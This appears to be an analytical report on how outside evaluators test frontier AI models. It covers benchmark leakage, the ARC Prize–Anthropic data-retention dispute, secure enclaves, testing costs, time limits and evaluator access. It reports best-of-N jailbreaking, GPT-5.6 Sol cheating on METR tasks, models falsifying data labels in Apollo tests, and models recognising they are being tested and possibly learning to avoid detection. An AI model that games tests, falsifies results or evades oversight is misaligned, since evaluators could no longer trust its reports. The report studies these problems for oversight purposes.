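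| Set | Who can see the questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and, during a test, the developer's servers | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | ARC Prize's own competition |

Secrecy makes a test harder to check, because outsiders who can't read the questions can't find errors in the answer key. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret while publishing everything else, including how the test-maker chooses its experts, checks for contamination and retires old questions. ARC Prize comes fairly close to this. It publishes its harness and testing rules, and an outside academic panel reviews its methods, though not every result.

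### How a private test still leaks

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send each question to the developer's servers as part of a prompt. Encryption protects the question on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The developer may then log the prompt and the model's answer, for example to investigate faults or detect misuse. A single run of the test exposes every question to this risk. The answer key stays with the evaluator, but someone who obtained the questions could work out the answers.

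ARC Prize acknowledges that this could cause limited leakage over time, so it calls the set "semi-private". It requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering. It also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for help could reveal a question to other websites. It generally restricts official tests of commercial models to companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has more to lose by tuning its model to one benchmark.

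Another defence is to replace the test. ARC Prize releases a new version roughly once a year, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months. A yearly schedule can therefore leave a long period without a suitable test, even without leaks.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and models normally score higher on them, so a leak would let the semi-private scores catch up. But on ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak would at first widen the gap. Once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets, the gap disappears whether or not anything has leaked.

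Even if a test's questions stay perfectly secret, a developer that knows the format can write similar puzzles and train on those. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private puzzle benchmark by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It also did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

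Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback and that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. So they disagree about how much of the ARC-AGI-3 gain carries over to other tasks, and neither benchmark can be used to determine what Anthropic trained on.

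These problems would not arise if the evaluator could run the model on its own computers. But the developer does not want to risk having its weights stolen, and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions, because anyone who has them can spoil the test. In ordinary API testing, the evaluator has to send its questions to the model, which stays under the developer's control.

### The dispute over Fable 5

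In June 2026, ARC Prize refused to accept a new Anthropic rule on data retention. Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June, the day it released Claude Fable 5, and sets it out in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company keeps all prompts to and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Organisations with zero-retention contracts had to switch retention on to use these models. Contracts for other models did not change.

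Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 would succeed is about 92%. A filter that examines requests one at a time could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic also wanted to detect espionage and extortion campaigns, and attackers using stolen customer accounts.

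Under the policy, Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

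ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its policy required zero data retention from every provider, so an exception for Anthropic would have been unfair to the others.

Both positions are reasonable. Anthropic had a real security problem, and it says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. But a test-maker has more to lose than most customers, because one leak can spoil a test permanently and the test-maker may never find out. The disagreement left the public without an official ARC score for Anthropic's most capable generally available model. By contrast, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported official results for all three versions of the test on the day Opus 5 was released, which suggests that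 the retention rule did not apply to that model.

### Were the tests ever run?

Businesses also objected to the rule. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and many of the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted said that retention made the models difficult to use. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule when it launched Fable 5.1 in early September, and offered eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that the interim offer covered Fable 5 too.

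ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5, though apparently not on everything. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

ARC Prize does not say when it tested Fable 5 or on what terms. The entry is dated 9 June, the model's release date, when the dispute was just beginning. Since ARC Prize requires zero retention from all providers, it most likely ran the tests under Anthropic's interim offer or a similar private arrangement.

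The ARC-AGI-3 scores may be missing because ARC Prize was protecting its newest questions, or because of cost or lack of time. Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either. However, The Decoder reported in July, citing ARC Prize, that "Fable-class" models had scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. It did not say which tasks the models were tested on, and a run on the public ones would not have exposed any secret questions.

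### What the replacement schemes change

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the 30-day period but moves the data to cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans the stored conversations for misuse, and the customer can manage the encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

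OpenAI still offers zero retention to approved business customers. In late August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for misuse across many requests. The data would be stored either on the customer's servers or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. The software would report only a label for the type of activity it found.

Both schemes would be better for a test-maker than storage under Anthropic's control, because a company can't lose, misuse or be ordered to produce data it doesn't have. In 2025, for example, a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

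However, the model still has to process each question on a server the evaluator does not control, and the developer's monitoring software still has to read it. When the two companies announced their schemes, neither had explained how software could scan data the company claimed it could not see, or published an independent audit. An evaluator would therefore still depend on the developer's promise.

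### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can replace part of that promise with a technical check. The chip keeps the enclave's data encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it by ordinary means. A test that releases only scores could work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and output a score. Both inspect the code and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
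2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is known as remote attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with its own record. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, along with keys that only the enclave can use.
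4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test with no connection to the internet, and marks the answers.
5. The enclave releases the score and erases the questions, answers and weights.

Releasing only a score reduces the risk of misuse. A dishonest evaluator could include a question about building a weapon, but the answer would never leave the enclave.

The score reveals very little about the weights. A test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so a score carries about 9 bits, while a model with 2.4 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each contains 9.6 trillion bits. The questions are harder to protect, because a developer could submit many slightly different models. If two versions differed only in how they answered one kind of question, the difference in their scores would show which answers were right. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of runs and have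 the enclave record a hash of the weights, which would also let the evaluator confirm that two runs used the same model.

Information can also escape through the hardware. The time a calculation takes, or its pattern of memory use, can reveal something about the data. Security researchers have extracted secrets from commercial enclaves by attaching devices to a server's memory, and a developer that owns the server is in the best position to try this. Running the test at a third party's data centre would protect the questions better, but the developer would have to trust the third party with its encrypted weights. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program they agreed on, since a bug in the program could release more than they intended.

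The largest drawback is that a score alone can be misleading. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining what the model had done. An enclave that counted those attempts as successes would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours, with no sign of the cheating. The enclave could send full transcripts to the evaluator alone, which would still hide the questions from the developer. But the evaluator would then receive the model's answers again, including anything dangerous in them.

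OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems. A flagship model is much harder to protect because it runs on many processors, and the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them.

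## Money, testing time and query limits

An evaluator with access to a flagship model and a hard enough test still has to pay for the run and finish it before the developer's deadline. Both have become harder as tests have moved from single questions to long tasks where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

### What makes up the cost of a run

If a test has *n* tasks and the model attempts each one *k* times, the total cost is roughly

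*C* = *nk*(*t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *t*ₒ*p*ₒ + *m* + *g*) + *h*

Here *t*ᵢ and *t*ₒ are the average numbers of input and output tokens per attempt, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are their prices. The machines that run the model's tools cost *m* per attempt, grading costs *g* per attempt, and *h* is the cost of the people who set up the test and check the results.

Agent tasks use many tokens because the harness normally sends the whole record of the work back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 50 steps require 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million input tokens. A hundred steps require 10.1 million, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples its input cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices per million input tokens of $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The input for the 50-step task would therefore cost about $38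 with Opus and $0.26 with Gemini. Many providers reduce this growth in cost through caching, which gives a discount on text they have recently processed.

The other costs can be just as large. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition research group, gives two examples. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and trains models for 24 hours in each. Renting the processors costs about $2,700, nearly half of the $5,500 total. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, and a second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. The agent's tokens cost about $8,000. Grading adds $1,320 with a small model as judge, but would add about $16,600 with the stronger o1, twice as much as the agent's tokens.

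Human review is the hardest part to scale. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs, then checked a sample by hand. They found eight attempts in which an agent had looked up the answer online instead of solving the task. They also discovered that one harness for a customer-service test contained examples from the test itself, but only after they had paid for the runs. If a person spent five minutes on each of the project's 21,730 attempts, the review would take about 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks.

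### What published evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), described in a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, tests agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its first round cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. The table compares this cost with those of single benchmarks, using the EvalEval Coalition's figures.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
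|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 research and assistance tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| HAL | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 |

The highest GAIA price does not include any caching discount. Spending more did not reliably produce better scores. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. An evaluator could save a lot of money with a better setup, but would have to try several to find it.

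Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), on the Online Mind2Web benchmark would cost about $20,000, half as much as all of HAL's other runs combined. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Later HAL data still has gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 HAL attempts by 54 models, but only 9 of those models appear on every benchmark, which the paper attributes to cost.

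Some agent tests are much cheaper. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 555 business tasks, reports costs of $4.77 for GPT-5.6 Luna, $106.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $191 for Claude Opus 5, excluding the simulator and judge. But the eight best models all scored between 80.7% and 83.6%, so the test barely separates them.

The EvalEval Coalition argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is plausible for a university group, since comparing six models on PaperBench with three repeats would cost about $170,000. It is less convincing for well-funded government institutes, because the coalition's article also notes that the UK AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps. Developers can help with the cost, as OpenAI did by giving HAL free API credits, but the evaluator then depends on the company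 it is testing.

### The price of repeating a test

HAL's $40,000 covered 81 model-benchmark pairs, or about $494 a pair. Kapoor and colleagues ran many pairs several times with different harnesses and reasoning settings, but ran each setup only once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) counts 242 full runs in a later copy of the data, which cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each. Running everything in the original HAL eight times would cost $320,000, or about $3,950 a pair.

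Averaging eight runs of an evaluation costs eight times as much as a single run and reduces the error from random variation between runs by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. It does not reduce the error from having too few tasks.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent is reliable, which a single run cannot. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, one agent solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in every one of eight runs. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, it would have solved 1.7% of them all eight times. It was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. By April 2026, HAL had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

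### How the budget changes the result

A spending limit can also lower a model's measured ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems associated with Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that software can check, so grading costs little. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. This capped the cost at $20,400 per model, or $102,000 for the five models tested.

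GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more. Each success on those three cost more than $300:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra scored 3% with the official budget. Across all attempts it solved 7% of the problems at least once, but this cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The 7% is not comparable with other models' scores, because only Astra got the extra attempts.

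The $20,000 is probably too low. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the harness counted spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's cheaper rates because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. At Astra's prices, attempts that hit the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. If all 65 attempts without a solution reached the limit, the run cost about $36,000 to $38,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and excluded the solution that had cost $405. Someone testing an unreleased model may not know what the test costs until it is over.

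### Why agent tests shrink so little

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. This works very well for static tests, in which a model answers separate questions. The EvalEval Coalition reports that researchers cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Others replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100 and predicted the full score with an error of about 2%. For agent tests, the coalition puts the possible reduction at only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

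A large static test has far more questions than are needed to rank models, and many of them separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. Agent benchmarks lack this surplus. Three of the eight that Ndzomga studied had 50 tasks or fewer, too few for a hundredfold cut. Success on one task also only weakly predicts success on another, with average correlations between 0.03 and 0.30. Using a different harness can change which tasks an agent solves, and each task kept in a shortened benchmark still requires a long, expensive run.

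Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. He checked the results by predicting the performance of agents he had left out when choosing the tasks. Across versions of this check, the best selection methods produced rankings that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the ranking from the full set of tasks. Predictions of the actual scores were much less stable, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest check but only 54% in the hardest.

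Ndzomga therefore recommends the method for rankings but advises against using it for claims about absolute ability. This makes it unsuitable for many safety evaluations. For example, a government that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack learns little from how the model ranks against others.

### Past pass rates and a new flagship

Choosing tasks by past pass rates helps least when the new model is stronger than all the earlier ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the earlier models were equally able, that the Rasch model holds, and that evaluators keep only the tasks those models passed 30% to 70% of the time. These tasks have difficulties within about 0.85 units of the earlier models' ability. A new model that is three units more able would pass them 90% to 98% of the time. The tasks it would pass about half the time are those the earlier models passed only 5% of the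 time, which the evaluators would have discarded.

The flagship would probably still rank first, but the reduced test would show little about the size of its lead. The evaluator also cannot easily use the old results to pick better tasks, because they do not show which of the tasks that every earlier model failed are harder. Adaptive selection has the same limitation.

Ndzomga acknowledges that a large jump in ability can make the chosen tasks unsuitable and that the evaluator then needs a full run. In that case, the method saves nothing on the model likely to cost the most to test. The method also needs full results from at least 5 to 10 agents before it can start, and closer to 15 to choose tasks stably.

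On Terminal-Bench, he chose tasks using earlier agents and tested the choice on agents that arrived over the next three and a half months. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.975. This suggests the filter works for typical new agents, but misranking one exceptional model would hardly change a correlation across dozens of agents.

### Falling prices and rising costs

Waiting for AI prices to fall has not made the best models cheaper for evaluators to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) analyzed token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and results on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by 3 to 18 times a year.

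The price of a given level of ability can fall while the cost of testing the best models rises, because the best models use far more computation per task. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, prices fall tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much. If the trends continued, a test that costs $10,000 on this year's flagship would cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year on a model of the same ability, and $30,000 to $180,000 on next year's flagship.

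The direction of these trends is better supported than their speed. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of record-setting models includes only five to seven models per benchmark, and their coding data are too sparse to establish that prices fell at all. They also leave out newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

An evaluator who wants to check an old claim can save money by waiting. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. But by the time a flagship model is cheap to test, its developer has already decided how to release it and may have replaced it.

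### Deadlines, shared endpoints and timeouts

More money does not help if the developer allows too little time. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single API endpoint with other testers, and its rate limit (a cap on how much they could send in a given period) stopped them from running large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

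Developers have reasons to keep testing windows short. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer ones need more staff supervision and can delay a release. A model may also change so much during 20 business days that the early results no longer describe the version customers get. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators often can't tell how long they need until they have studied a developer's systems, so a fixed period makes them more likely to run out of time.

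The tasks are also getting longer. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel in July that models would soon be able to work for weeks, according to The Information. He said evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

Evaluators limit the length of each attempt to keep tests manageable, but these limits affect the score. Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. A model that needs 12 minutes to solve a task with a 15-minute limit will fail if a busy endpoint adds 4 minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined about 60 published sources of benchmark results and found that 77% did not document a time limit and 69% did not document a token limit. Readers of those sources can't tell whether the tests had no limit or had one that went unreported.

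A token limit can make a model impossible to measure. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B answered none of a set of science questions when it had 4,096 tokens for each, because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. With 8,192 tokens, it answered 59% of them. Counting the unfinished attempts as failures would have produced a score of zero because of the tester's token limit. The paper recommends publishing the share of questions answered next to every accuracy figure, which would expose the problem with little extra work.

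The model or its API can also change during a run, and the risk grows with the length of the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that an update to OpenAI's API broke several of their harnesses. If the weights change partway through a test, the score mixes results from two versions of the model.

### A test under a query cap

Axios does not give figures for the rate limits, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If *s* testers share an endpoint equally and it processes *R* tokens a minute, a test takes at least

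*T* = *nkts* / *R*

minutes, where *t* is the number of tokens per attempt. HAL made about 2,400 attempts per model, and its logs average about 115,000 tokens per attempt. Suppose the endpoint allows 500,000 tokens a minute around the clock. The table shows how long a test of this size would take, first with HAL's average and then with tasks ten times as long.

| Tokens per attempt | Passes through the test | One tester has the endpoint | Five testers share it |
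|---|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | 1 | 9 hours | 1.9 days |
| 115,000 | 8 | 3.1 days | 15 days |
| 1,150,000 | 1 | 3.8 days | 19 days |
| 1,150,000 | 8 | 31 days | 153 days |

In a four-day window, a tester with a fifth of the endpoint's capacity could complete two passes of the shorter tasks or about a fifth of one pass of the longer ones. HAL cut its running time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines at once, but renting more machines would not help under a cap because they would all share the same token allowance.

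Very long tasks can take up most of the testing period even without a cap. A FrontierMath Erdős attempt can last 72 hours, so a single round with every problem running at once could take three of the four days. If the tester then found a fault in the harness, there would not be enough time to repeat the round.

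## Which evaluator can examine which model

The four requirements combine into one rule. An evaluator *E* can run a diagnostic *D* on a model *M* only if:

1. *E* has at least the access to *M* that *D* needs.
2. *E* has a test that matches *M*'s ability, and can afford to let *M*'s developer see the questions.
3. *E* can pay for the run and finish it in the time allowed.
4. *E* may report the result.

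If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, feasibility is their product:

*F*(*E*, *D*, *M*) = access × test × resources × reporting

In a table of evaluators against models, a single failed condition leaves a cell empty. More money cannot make up for missing access, and a good test does not help if the contract forbids publishing the results.

### Two evaluators, one model

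GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the rule has to specify the evaluator and the diagnostic as well as the model. METR tested Sol in June 2026, when OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness.

Apollo Research also tested Sol, but without access to its chain of thought. In September, Apollo measured how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. The natural comparison was with Sol, but Apollo had not seen Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

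Apollo could still compare Astra's behaviour with Sol's. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 runs for Sol. But Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised the test.

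Even with its better access, METR could not determine from its evaluation of Sol whether training was teaching OpenAI's models to avoid detection instead of behaving well. It concluded that answering this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

A 1 or a 0 also oversimplifies the fourth condition. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review was informally understood to cover only confidential material and did not change METR's conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

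Even ordinary customers may not all get the same model. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. An evaluator who sends many hacking prompts could plausibly be placed in that group and end up testing a more cautious model than other customers use.

### The documented cases

The table below covers eight evaluators and draws mainly on published records from 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluation reports as of 20 November, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments as of 6 August. The university group is from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), which worked with the chip company Nvidia. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's benchmark of scientific ideas. One entry for Artificial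 Analysis comes from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), which used the evaluator's leaderboard to choose models.

Evidence is most limited for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a reposted article and a weak source, reports that OpenAI's collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI included non-public tools and design details. It does not establish what CAISI could use in 2026.

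| Evaluator | Restricted flagship | Filtered public flagship | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with raw chain of thought, per METR | No report on GPT-6 Astra or a Fable model listed, per METR | Last report in June 2025, per METR |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol without chain of thought, per OpenAI; no Mythos model listed, per Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra for three days, per OpenAI | None listed, per Apollo Research |
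| UK AISI | Pre-release Claude Mythos Preview, depth of access unknown, per UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra with raw chain of thought, per OpenAI | Unknown |
| CAISI | Unknown | Unknown for 2026; some non-public material in 2025, per *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* | Unknown |
| Epoch AI | Mythos Preview, using other testers' scores, per Epoch AI | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, per Adamczewski and Bloom | Unknown |
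| ARC Prize | Unknown | GPT-6 Astra, per OpenAI | Unknown |
| Artificial Analysis | A score for Gemini 4 Carbon, per The Indian Express; who ran the test is unknown | Claude Fable 5 with fallback, per Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 ranked by August, per Agarwal and Jain |
| University group (HKUST) | No Mythos model tested, per Mo and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol through an internal gateway, per Mo and colleagues | 27 open-weight models through a commercial service, per Mo and colleagues |

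GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two columns because OpenAI first restricted access to it and later released it generally. METR's list covers only reports, so METR may have tested models that are not on it. For example, it tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before that model's release.

Access can also differ between models. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full chain of thought for three Claude models but not for GPT-5. By September, the UK institute was working with Astra's raw chain of thought. None of these records mentions an outside evaluator reading the activations of a closed flagship model.

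### Scores at second hand

Evaluators without access to a restricted model can analyse what others have published about it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined scores, many of them taken from system cards, leaderboards and published graphs, on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

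The analysis also explains why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Several of the early tests used to compare them were nearly saturated, and the difference became clear only with newer, harder ones. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. A filled cell can therefore mislead if the evaluator tested an earlier version than the one in use.

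Anyone who compiles scores depends on what the original testers disclose. The UK institute reported how often Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack but not its average progress, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out. The security company XBOW, which had access to the model, published results from an internal benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm the details. The company that made another test, CyScenarioBench, confirmed in June that different developers' scores were comparable, but this was no longer true of the scores Anthropic published in November.

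Developers can more easily fill a whole row of the table. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran one set of simulations on at least 14 models, including its own restricted Mythos Preview, rivals' API models such as GPT-5.5, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to include its restricted model, and it could test rivals' models through their APIs. However, it has an interest in how its own models compare.

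Outside evaluators' findings on restricted models may also reach the public through the developer. Anthropic published results from Eleos AI Research in its system card for Mythos Preview and corrected them the next day to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers cannot catch such errors without a separate report.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

An evaluator who wants to study a model's internals can avoid the access problem by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone may download. No developer has to approve the test or see its private questions, and the downloaded copy cannot change or disappear during the test. Researchers can also train the model further, as in AuditBench.

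Open-weight models also tend to show their reasoning, so *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* relied mainly on them for its recent transcripts. Mo and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V4 Pro with its reasoning visible and found that in every transcript they captured, the model checked its idea against earlier research without being asked.

Hardware costs and licence terms can still limit evaluation. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, so an evaluator would need at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. The HKUST group instead used a commercial service, which gave it no access to activations. The MiniMax-M2.7 licence requires written permission for commercial use, which could affect a company that sells evaluations.

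The main drawback is that open-weight models are weaker. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by about four months, and in July the UK institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a four-month lag still held when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the best open-weight model would have been about as capable as the leading models of early July. Anthropic was then selling Fable 5, which it has since replaced twice.

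Outside evaluators often run their deepest diagnostics on models less capable than the ones of most concern. This is acceptable if the findings also hold for stronger models. A researcher who builds a probe on an open-weight model might expect it to work on a flagship model, but nobody outside the developer can check without access to the flagship's activations.

### Do findings carry over to stronger models?

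AgentIdeaBench partly tests this assumption, because the HKUST group first studied mostly open-weight models and then added closed ones. In the benchmark, a model proposes a new scientific hypothesis under two conditions. In the static condition, the model reads a fixed set of papers. In the active condition, it gets only the name of a research field and can make up to ten calls to a literature search tool. Three other language models score each hypothesis from 1 to 10.

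By the researchers' criterion, the active scores, for which models had to search, distinguished 62% of pairs in the stronger half of the original 28 models, compared with 12% for the static scores. Stronger models also gained more from searching. The quarter of models with the lowest static scores lost 0.18 points on average when they had to search, and the quarter with the highest gained 0.76.

Mo and colleagues measured this pattern as the correlation between a model's static score and its gain from searching. It weakened as they added closed models:

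| Models included | Number | Correlation | Variation in gains explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set (27 open-weight, one available only through an API) | 28 | 0.695 | 48% |
| Plus 5 Gemini models and 25 from OpenAI and Anthropic | 58 | 0.311 | 10% |
| Plus 5 frontier models from 2026 | 63 | 0.182 | 3% |

The last correlation is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). Someone who studied only the original set would have concluded that stronger models benefit more from searching, which is wrong for several of the strongest. A straight line fitted to the 28 original models predicts a gain of about 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score fell by 0.02. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.25.

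The researchers first tried the five closed Gemini models and found a correlation of 0.88, but so few models gave only weak evidence of a successful replication. The correlation later fell, and about three quarters of the fall came from the 25 OpenAI and Anthropic models together with the Gemini ones, before the researchers included the five frontier models.

The fall could mean that strong models really benefit less from searching, perhaps because they already know the literature, or that the scoring leaves them too little room to improve. Sol scored 6.90 in the static condition, and the predicted gain would have taken it to about 9.2. That was not a realistic score, since a set of award-winning papers rewritten in the same format averaged only 7.71. But Claude Opus 5 reached 7.14 with searching, so Sol had some room to improve. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two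 explanations apart and limit their main claim to the original set.

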